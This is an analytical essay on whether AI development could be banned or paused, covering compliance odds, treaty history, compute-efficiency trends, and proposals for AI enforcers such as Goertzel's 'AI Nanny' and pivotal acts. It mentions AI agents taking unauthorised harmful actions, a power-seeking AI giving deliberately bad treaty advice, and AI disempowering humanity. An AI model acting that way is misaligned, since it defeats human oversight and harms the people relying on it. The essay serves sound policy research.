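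In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an answer on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments regulate most technology far too much, which at least shows that governments can do it. For example, every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. A ban on AI development would also affect few people directly, since hardly anyone has dozens of top AI chips at home. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the danger.

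Commercial pressure may also be weaker than it looks. Grace points out that after Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is only weak evidence about AI, because some of the world's richest companies are competing to build it, whereas hardly anyone was pursuing penicillin.

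Slowing a field is also easier than stopping it. A clumsy rule that blocked nine AI projects out of ten would slow AI development, but the tenth could still build a superintelligence. Grace's argument is mainly about slowing AI down, and she complains that people treat any imperfect restraint as worthless.

The comparison with a car is also weak because people can build AI without understanding it. A language model's abilities come from training and aren't written by hand. Not knowing how the finished system works makes it hard to build AI safely, but it hasn't stopped people from building it.

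### One builder, many refrainers

A ban has to stop everyone who could build superintelligence, year after year, while those trying to build it can fail any number of times and need to succeed only once.

Suppose ten governments or companies could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance every year of deciding to break the ban. The chance that all ten comply is about 82% in the first year, but less than 2% over twenty years. This chance depends on the number of potential builders multiplied by the number of years, so a hundred builders would be as likely to comply for two years as ten would for twenty.

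These odds improve greatly if someone enforces the ban. If inspectors stop nine out of ten violators in time, the chance that the ban holds for twenty years rises to 67%. If they stop 99 out of 100, it rises to 96%. A ban can therefore hold even if some people don't want to comply, as long as inspectors stop nearly all violators in time.

The example treats the ten decisions as independent, but they wouldn't be. One government's cheating could quickly persuade the others to abandon the ban, while a frightening accident could make all of them more willing to comply.

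For now, the "one builder" is also a large organisation. A company that needs 100,000 chips for months also needs suppliers, electricity, money and hundreds of employees who keep quiet, and losing any of these could stop it. Needing only one success will be a much bigger advantage if a small group can ever build dangerous AI by itself.

### Agreement, trust and will

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes it so hard to agree to stop building AI. She names four leaders of AI companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who say AI poses a huge and imminent risk but keep building it. Grace doubts they would fail to get a pause if they all decided they wanted one, since they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She also sees no reason to assume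 that China's leader can't be persuaded by arguments or incentives.

If she is right, a lack of intelligence isn't what prevents a ban. A likelier explanation is that each of the four would rather build AI than let someone else build it, and doesn't trust the others to stop. Investors might also replace a chief executive who stopped.

Whether rivals can trust each other depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Grace shows this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit to build AI. If either player builds it, there is some chance of a catastrophe, in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built AI, that player takes 10 units from the other.

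With a 50% chance of catastrophe, your average result is:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

With the same payoffs, copying your rival is best if the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is best no matter what your rival does, and above 90%, holding back is.

Grace invented these numbers for illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. Human extinction is surely much worse than losing your possessions to a rival. If a catastrophe means losing 100 units instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Two governments that shared this view could be close to the point where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

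Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes a similar argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. But each side still needs to expect cooperation before it will cooperate, so a government that says its rival will certainly cheat may cause the rival to do so. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger might build AI anyway.

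Greater intelligence might help governments design inspections or explain the risks, but it could also help them cheat, and it wouldn't necessarily make them trust each other.

Carlsmith answers the objection that governments will never try hard enough by arguing that political will could change quickly as AI starts to transform people's lives. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows what determined governments can do, but several of the Allies had already been invaded or attacked, whereas a ban on AI would have to come before anyone had suffered the worst of the harm.

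He is more optimistic about regulation within one country, because governments already require companies to show that aircraft and nuclear power stations are safe. There is no world government to do this across countries, and he isn't sure people should want one.

### What history shows

Governments and scientists have held back many valuable technologies. Grace's examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also avoided genetically altering babies without much explicit coordination, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it.

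In many of these cases, only some countries held back. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building new ones, and farmers in North and South America grow genetically modified crops that most European farmers don't. Human cloning is a better precedent because almost every country has refrained from it, but a country that cloned people would gain little over its rivals.

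Nuclear weapons give a country a large advantage, so they are a harder test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do, which is a great success by comparison. But three countries have carried out their first nuclear test since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and one of them, North Korea, joined the treaty and later announced its withdrawal. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban that worked as well as this treaty would still fail.

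Other agreements failed because members exploited gaps in them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. In 1899 Germany and several other countries promised not to use projectiles to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915 and argued that cylinders weren't projectiles.

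Treaties also take time to negotiate. The times in the table run from the start of formal talks until governments adopted or signed the treaty, and they are approximate because people can disagree about when talks began.

| Treaty | Talks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | 1986–87 | 9 months |
| SALT I, on American and Soviet nuclear arms | 1969–72 | 2½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–68 | 3 years |
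| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–72 | 3 years |
| Paris Agreement, on climate | 2011–15 | 4 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, on nuclear tests | 1958–63 | 5 years |
| START I, on American and Soviet nuclear arms | 1982–91 | 9 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–93 | 13 years |

The median is about three and a half years. Talks that began in late 2026 and took that long would finish in mid-2030, by which time Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field. The table leaves out talks that never produced a treaty, which makes success look more likely than it is.

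Little of the time it took to reach past treaties seems to have gone into writing the text. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took over a decade to want a treaty enough to negotiate one, but the negotiations then took only nine months. The test ban talks stalled for years over inspections. In July 1963, negotiators finished in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

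A quick AI treaty could use the same approach by limiting huge training runs and leaving small research projects alone. But small research projects could make the forbidden training runs easier to carry out, which underground nuclear tests didn't do for forbidden tests in the open air.

### Why a ban gets harder to keep

*Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* describes Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The name comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years.

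Nobody has measured this rate, but even a fall this slow would lower the minimum IQ by 20 points over 30 years. If it fell from 150 to 130, the share of people clever enough would rise about 50-fold, from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 44. A ban that is much easier than building AI at first could therefore become much harder than building it.

Yudkowsky makes the point more seriously in a passage Grace quotes. He expects that within two years of one actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He thinks that if the most powerful actors all hold back, they will only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

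For AI, compute is easier to measure than IQ. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model of a given ability would need 3⁵ = 243 times less compute after five years. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would then take about 410 of the same chips for the same length of time.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Carlsmith uses one by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months. A 2020 OpenAI estimate, based on image recognition, found a slower halving time of 16 months. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

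| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| Threefold example | 3 times | 243 times |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 4,096 times |

Carlsmith calculates that, at the central rate, a rogue developer with 10% of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half years.

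A small hidden project might gain less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the past improvement appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly.

These estimates also come from years when AI research was legal and growing. Scher guessed that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the gain over five years would be about 1.7-fold instead of 243-fold. Progress might slow less, because the researchers who stopped might not be the ones who would have made the most important discoveries. But even if progress continued at 32% of its old speed (the square root of 10%), the gain would be less than sixfold. An effective ban on research could therefore matter more than the exact rate of progress without one.

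The hard part of a ban is making it effective, especially in another country. Carlsmith thinks that governments could deter most illegal research at home, but that a government would struggle to rule out a secret state project abroad. He is also frightened by the surveillance needed to be confident that no such project exists. AI that does research could speed up even a project that has very few people.

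He still thinks a large coalition could limit compute well enough to prevent catastrophe for at least a few years, perhaps with limits that get stricter as training gets more efficient. He is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

### Gan's model of a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) how a pause between two rival countries could become harder to sustain even if neither improves its AI. In his main example, one country is six months behind the other.

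The follower makes progress by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader, but it has less and less left to learn as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six.

If both countries agreed to pause for 36 months, their best AI systems would stay the same, but their compute would keep doubling every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a secret project could work twice as fast after a year. The follower would catch up in 8.6 months if it began cheating one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years.

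Each country also weighs whether to cheat. In the model, the outcome is worth 2.5 to a country if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheating country gets only 1.0. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, because the average value of cheating is then no more than 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

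As cheating gets faster, inspectors have less time to discover it, so they need more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. The cost to each country is:

monitoring cost = 27 × 0.383 ÷ months the follower needs to catch up

The 0.383 comes from the 32% chance of discovery, and the 27 is the price that the model sets for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring cost per country |
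|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

Holding back is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than that, so the two countries can no longer sustain a voluntary pause, although the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

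Gan separately considers two ways to extend the pause. If both countries also do the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Assuming this cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, the countries can sustain the pause until month 25.5.

Halving the price of monitoring extends the result to month 31.8. The pause doesn't fail then, but the model's calculation no longer applies, because the leader would restart on schedule at the end of the 36 months, before a cheat could catch up. If the price doubles, the pause can't start at all.

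The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the ones for how much each country values survival or control. The limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either compute doubled every three months or the leader needed two months to restart. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, too quickly for a pause to begin at the original monitoring price.

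The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. Under its figures, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. Cheating would be much less tempting if only finishing first mattered.

Greater danger doesn't always make agreement easier. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. In that case, at the original monitoring price, the pause works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous.

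A more serious limitation is that the model requires only enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Enough monitoring to cut that to 5% would cost each country about 6.7 at the start of the pause, more than four times what holding back is worth to it. If one secret success could kill everyone, a pause that the model counts as sustainable could still be far too risky.

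### Ending the ban

Even a ban that works has drawbacks that give reasonable people grounds to refuse it or to want it lifted. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a ban around the world could concentrate power in one country or project. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments. But he says that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too, and that governments could spread oversight across independent bodies and set dates for their powers to expire.

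A ban also delays whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases or preventing other catastrophes. Carlsmith roughly estimates that 0.75% of people die each year, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily cut the risk that much each year at first, but might not keep doing so for decades. People who expect less from that research would want the ban to end sooner.

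To restart development safely, someone has to decide which AI is safe enough to build. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. An international regulator would need staff that both the United States and China trust with their most valuable secrets, and any leak could help a hidden project. Carlsmith suggests more neutral evaluators, or using AI to help check, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

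Governments could postpone this problem by agreeing only to stop and settling the terms for restarting later. Such an agreement might last much longer than they intended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society will end up with an indefinite ban in practice, and notes that some existing bans may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. An AI ban could become unenforceable before the safety problem is solved, because cheaper training would let more people break it.

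## Could an AI of limited capability enforce a ban?

If cheaper training eventually lets more people break a ban than inspectors can catch, governments might use an AI to enforce it. The AI would have to be capable enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence, but not so capable that people lose control of it. Yudkowsky thinks no such AI exists, because any AI able to enforce the ban would itself be dangerous.

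He is probably right about an AI that has to impose a ban on governments that refuse it, but his argument is much weaker for an AI that only helps enforce a ban governments have already accepted.

### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described the best-known design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People could use that time to work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted and how to build it.

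Goertzel would also program the Nanny to:

- avoid changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence;
- help to abolish disease and scarcity;
- avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- stay open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel expects people to get steadily worse at monitoring dangerous technology, because doing great harm takes less and less money and intelligence. But in 2011 he thought they could build a Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried. So in his view, people could build an AI capable of enforcing a ban that they aren't capable of enforcing themselves.

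The Nanny is "limited" only in comparison with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Goertzel suggests that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. An AI that capable would come after AIs of limited capability, so people would have to survive the creation of one superhuman AI before it could protect them from others.

According to the reasoning and AI website LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that to make a Nanny safe, programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. To follow the rule about majority opposition, for example, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. It would also have to understand that it mustn't change their opinions first. A programmer who could specify all this correctly would have solved a large part of the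 alignment problem.

Goertzel thinks the hardest part is keeping an AI's goals stable while it makes itself vastly more intelligent. The Nanny would never do this, which would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to get its goals right at the start. He admits that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to listen when people tell it that it has misunderstood them. He answers "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw when it was too late to switch the Nanny off.

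### Narrow AI as a police force

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, thinks Goertzel's Nanny is too close to superintelligence to control easily. He proposes a worldwide surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, software good at watching people and predicting their actions but not at much else. He says China already has a similar but more limited system for preventing ordinary crime.

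Software like this could save a lot of labour. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers, 300 of whom work on secret AI projects, and reviewing one programmer's activity takes an hour a month. Reviewing everyone would take nearly 190,000 full-time staff. If software flagged 99% of those on secret projects and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programmers, it would pick out about 300,000 people a month, and fewer than 2,000 staff could review them.

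Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be guilty, though, so nobody should let the software make arrests by itself. The guilty would also try to look innocent, which would probably lower the 99%.

This kind of software might well be safe to run. But in an earlier step of Turchin's plan, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, presumably because other countries wouldn't otherwise accept the surveillance. An AI that could give one country so much power would be dangerous even if it had very few skills.

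### What a pivotal act is for

People who discuss these plans often use the term "pivotal act", usually for an action that uses AI to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence, a black ace is a fatal one, and most of the other cards don't matter. Dealing continues until an ace comes up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that slows the deal by 1% isn't, because the same aces are still in the deck.

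By this standard, many bans wouldn't count as pivotal acts. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes stretching the term to cover anything that delays AI for a few years or decades. Arbital itself treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology as a borderline case. So even if no limited AI could perform a pivotal act, one might still help governments maintain a ten-year pause, which could be very valuable if researchers used the time well.

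### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. He sets a lower bar there than Arbital does, since the act only has to stop other AI from destroying the world a year or so later. He calls an AI "passively safe" if its weakness alone makes it safe, so that it couldn't cause a catastrophe whatever it tried to do. His argument is a dilemma:

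- If an AI is weak enough to be passively safe, it can't do anything decisive that people couldn't already do without it.
- If an AI is strong enough to do something decisive that people can't, it is also strong enough to be dangerous, so its builders have to align it first.

A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky says, but building one doesn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

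He thinks people can't solve the problem alone because the people they need to stop are about as capable as they are. To beat such opponents, they would need an AI that could do things they were nowhere near working out themselves. He compares running that AI to running a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. The AI would also have to succeed without much practice, since nobody gets a thousand attempts at such an act.

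Yudkowsky made the same argument in a 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He said that in the best case, only a few groups will have AGI for the first three months to two years, and one of them will have to use it to prevent disaster before too many others catch up. If preventing disaster didn't require superintelligence, he said, people could do it right away, but he knew of no way they could.

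Since then he and Soares have argued for an international ban that governments would enforce mostly by ordinary means. The dilemma only rules out relying on weak AI to do what people can't, so it isn't an objection to such a ban. If anything, it is a reason for people not to wait for AI to prevent the danger.

### Between weak and dangerous

The dilemma fails if some AI is safe but still far better than people at something decisive. Ngo thought this was plausible. He pointed out that evolution shaped human brains to compete for power much more than to do science. AI might therefore match Einstein at science well before it became comparably good at taking over the world. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he also notes that AI met several of its field's grand challenges with much less general intelligence than people had expected.

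Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He thought people could plausibly build an AI that was superhuman at proving theorems and had no dangerous ambitions. He said that if a proof could save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. But he knew of no such proof, and he thought the skills behind more useful work were too close to the dangerous ones to separate, just as you can't build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones.

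Events since 2021 partly support both Ngo and Yudkowsky. As Ngo expected, some AI is very useful but can't yet overpower humanity. GPT-6 Astra is an example, since it can solve mathematics problems that almost nobody else can. But it can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which fits Yudkowsky's view that skills tend to develop together.

Ngo suggested that an AI could also be kept in the middle band if it reasoned well for a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing over a week or a month. Such an AI could check a data centre's records every morning but couldn't carry out a long plan of its own. Yudkowsky considered this limit a sensible precaution, but warned that information could leak past it. People could also remove the limit on purpose. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from software that preserved its earlier reasoning, and a government in a hurry might give its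 enforcement AI the same upgrade.

A weak AI isn't necessarily safe, either. In 2026 AI agents took some harmful, unauthorised actions, although none of the agents was capable enough to threaten humanity. How much harm an agent can do depends on what people connect it to. A mediocre AI that can only write reports might waste an inspector's time, but if it could also shut down data centres, it could cut off a hospital. The consequences could be far worse if it wrongly accused a nuclear power of breaking the ban.

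### Speed and scale

Even if people could already do anything a weak AI can do, the AI could do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. Codebreakers in the Second World War could in principle have tested the settings of the German Enigma machine by hand, but most of the messages would have been useless by the time they finished. The machines they built did nothing a patient clerk couldn't do, but they worked fast enough for many messages to be read while they were still useful.

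In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that once AI can do something at all, it can soon do more of it than the whole human species. Soares, who moderated, thought one real disagreement between the two might be over how useful relatively shallow AI becomes before anything dangerous happens.

Whether an AI of limited capability could enforce a ban depends on what makes enforcement difficult. If there are too few inspectors to read every log, an AI that reads logs could help a lot without being given control of anything. But if a government has expelled the inspectors, the AI would have no logs to read. Yudkowsky's dilemma is about this harder case, in which someone has to overcome opponents who don't want to stop building AI.

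### Does the lack of an example prove anything?

MIRI's essay says that people have looked for a weak pivotal act, that nobody has named one, and that there is no reason to expect one to exist. How much the failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose you start with a 30% credence that a weak pivotal act exists, and a 60% credence that someone would have published it by now if it did. Hearing of none should then lower your first credence to about 15%. That is a substantial drop, but it leaves far more doubt than Yudkowsky's confident wording suggests.

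The people who think hardest about this may also keep their best ideas to themselves, which would make the lack of published examples weaker evidence. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he uses the destruction of all the world's AI chips only as a stand-in, to show how powerful an act has to be. He doesn't say what act he actually has in mind, but he thinks it is just as politically unacceptable.

Looking for a single dramatic action might also be a mistake. A critic commenting on a post by Critch complains that it leads people to overlook small changes that add up. If each of ten modest measures stopped 20% of the secret projects that got past the others, together they would stop about 89%. That might be enough if each remaining project would need years of luck to build anything dangerous, but not if any one of them could soon kill everyone.

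### Many institutions instead of one company

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is safer for many institutions and countries to change the world together, a piece at a time, than for one group to make the same change all at once. He accepts that humanity may need ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to an AI company planning to use its AI to shut down all its rivals by force.

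Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who hear of it, perhaps from former employees, have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. The company attracts people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as an enemy, and they may come to distrust each other too. If the company ever gets the AI it wants, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, whether or not the AI is ready.

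Critch sketched an alternative in which much better computer security and a distributed network of equipment would shut down any machines that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening than his own example only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

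Those questions apply at least as strongly to a company acting alone. Governments that share control of enforcement can each object when another abuses it, whereas outsiders can do little about abuse by a company with sole control. But a shared system takes longer to set up, and Yudkowsky assumes that there may be only months available.

Another commenter points out that "safer" can mean either causing less harm yourself or reducing harm overall. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus. This prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a group that refuses to attempt a pivotal act won't cause a disaster by attempting one, but someone else's AI might still cause a disaster that the act would have prevented. The argument matters only if the act would probably have worked, and it doesn't address Critch's worry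 that merely intending a pivotal act makes everyone else more reckless.

### How much time enforcement would buy

An AI that stopped every rival project might still delay superintelligence for less time than its owners hoped, because the owners could become the next danger. They would have the best AI in the world and no competitors, but they would still have plenty of reasons to build something better, such as curing a dying relative or finishing the job before they lost an election. Members of a coalition might also disagree about what kind of superintelligence they wanted and rush to settle the question while they still had the votes.

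A hidden project could also overtake the enforcement AI. Suppose governments freeze the enforcement AI's abilities as part of the ban, and the best hidden project is four years behind at the pre-ban pace of progress. If the project advances at half that pace, it catches up in eight years. Governments could keep improving the enforcement AI, but they would be doing the research they had banned for everyone else. Goertzel's Nanny is less vulnerable to being overtaken because it starts so far ahead. He compares it to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a roomful of chimps.

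An AI could also enforce a ban so well that people couldn't lift it when they wanted to. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) sets the Nanny's term at 200 years, a somewhat arbitrary figure, and says people could run it again if they still had no solution by then. If they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180. Goertzel also considers a Nanny designed to prevent dramatically superhuman AI forever. If people later changed their minds, they might have no way to undo that.

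### Who controls the enforcer

People who disagree about almost everything else here agree that an AI able to watch the whole world would give someone power they could abuse. Goertzel calls his own proposal "odious", though he says the same of government and thinks both may be necessary. Turchin describes his as a surveillance state. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch were also about this risk.

Goertzel considers whether the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. His first answer is that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might torture them for the password. This isn't very reassuring, since the Nanny's robots could protect the developers. His other answer, an open and democratic international project, is better, but it requires much of the cooperation that people might hope the Nanny would make unnecessary.

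Surveillance by AI is also easier to abuse than surveillance by people. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and a government that relies on so many staff risks some of them leaking secrets or refusing orders. With the flagging software described earlier, fewer than 2,000 staff could keep some watch over 30 million programmers, and a leader could find 2,000 loyal people much more easily than 90,000.

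Governments could reduce the danger by having the AI monitor only chips and data centres, and by sharing control of it among countries that distrust each other. But small research projects need very few chips, so a government that worried about them would always have a reason to start monitoring people as well.

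## Could AI help people agree on a ban before AI becomes too dangerous?

An AI too weak to force a ban on anyone could still help governments agree to one. An interpreter can't make two leaders sign a treaty, but without her they might never find out that they want the same thing. AI could also help without forcing anyone, by warning governments of danger, suggesting terms, or checking that each side keeps its word. But it would have to do so before any AI became too dangerous to stop.

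### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, proposes using AI labour to improve three things:

- safety research, so that people can build more capable AI without losing control of it;
- the assessment of risk, so that they know how dangerous the next step is;
- restraint, so that they can hold back when the next step is too dangerous.

He describes two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement. In the other, AI that is already safe helps people with the three tasks above, which lets them use more capable AI safely. The second loop has to outpace the first or slow it down.

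Carlsmith calls the best time to do this the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to greatly improve all three but can't disempower humanity, given the defences people have in place. Suppose AI becomes that useful at one level of capability and could disempower humanity at eight times that level. If capability doubles every four months, the sweet spot lasts a year. If AI speeds up its own development so that capability doubles every two months, it lasts six months. Better defences would lengthen the sweet spot by raising the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

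Carlsmith isn't sure people will benefit from a sweet spot, in which AI is useful enough to help but not yet dangerous. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or pass through the sweet spot too quickly. People might also fail to get good work out of it. This last problem could be severe for a ban, because nobody can quickly check whether advice about a treaty was good. A power-seeking AI would also have a reason to give bad advice about a treaty limiting AI.

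If people can sustain only limited restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, when AI can do the most with the extra time. But he points out that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would have practised cooperating and built some of the institutions needed. And people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

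The plan is partly circular. People would need restraint to keep AI at the stage where it can help but isn't yet too dangerous, and restraint is one of the things they want AI to help them achieve. They might manage it in small steps. For example, AI could help two governments agree on a three-month halt, which would give them time to negotiate a longer one.

### A different sweet spot for each task

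John, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, objects that it treats capability as a single number, though he considers this reasonable in a simple model. He is more critical of the idea that there is a highest level of AI that people can handle safely. He argues that a company that did everything right could safely handle much more capable AI than a real company that makes the usual mistakes, and that humanity's survival also depends on what every company does, not only the most careful one.

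Carlsmith replied that he knew about these complications and left them out to keep the model simple. In his later essay on restraint, he warns that thinking of AI progress as a single line can mislead people.

The sweet spot depends heavily on how fast AI's separate skills improve. Suppose AI becomes useful for a treaty when its negotiating skill reaches 100, and dangerous when its skill at AI research reaches 100. Negotiation is now at 80 and improves by 10% a year, while research is at 60 and improves by 40% a year. Research reaches 100 about ten months before negotiation does, so there is no sweet spot. If people slowed the improvement in research to 20% a year, negotiation would reach 100 first, leaving a sweet spot of five or six months.

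Carlsmith suggests that AI may need less capability to help people coordinate than to help with alignment research. If so, it could help with coordination earlier, while it is less dangerous. But he also says that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so extra AI labour may do less for it than for technical research. For example, adding more AI advisers wouldn't change a president's mind proportionally faster.

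### Four tools for a treaty

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes six ways that AI could help groups cooperate, ranked roughly by how achievable they are with present technology. Four of them are directly relevant to a ban. The most achievable come first in the table.

| Tool | What it could do for a ban | What stands in the way |
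|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Collect objections from many delegations and redraft the text | Delegates who lie to the AI or manipulate it |
| Automated negotiation | Search for deals on behalf of each government | Weak security, and AI that tells its users what they want to hear |
| Arbitration | Rule on whether a training run broke the treaty | Poor judgement, conflicting evidence, and no proof of neutrality |
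| Confidential monitoring | Examine secret records and report only whether a country complied | The need for extremely high reliability |

Forethought considers it already fairly feasible for an AI to facilitate agreement within a group. The AI would talk briefly and privately with each of perhaps 3 to 300 people, summarise where they agree and disagree, and keep revising a proposal until most of them could accept it.

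In automated negotiation, each government would have an AI delegate, and the delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator. A government could tell the mediator its real limits without revealing them to its rival. This is valuable because if a country openly offers a two-year pause and the talks fail, its rival still learns that it was willing to pause.

Even with a trustworthy mediator, each side can gain by lying about what it would accept. Suppose America would accept a pause of up to five years and China wants at least three, and the mediator picks the midpoint of the limits they report. If both are honest, they get four years. America can get a shorter pause by claiming that four years is its limit, and China can get a longer one by claiming that it needs at least four and a half. If both do this, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have accepted four years. Forethought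 acknowledges that no design can completely remove the incentive to misrepresent.

For confidential monitoring, two countries would agree on the questions an AI auditor should answer. The auditor would examine one country's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers to both countries. It would also report how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it, and then delete the records. But an auditor that sees only digital records could be fooled by elaborate fakes. One of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to tell whether its surroundings are real.

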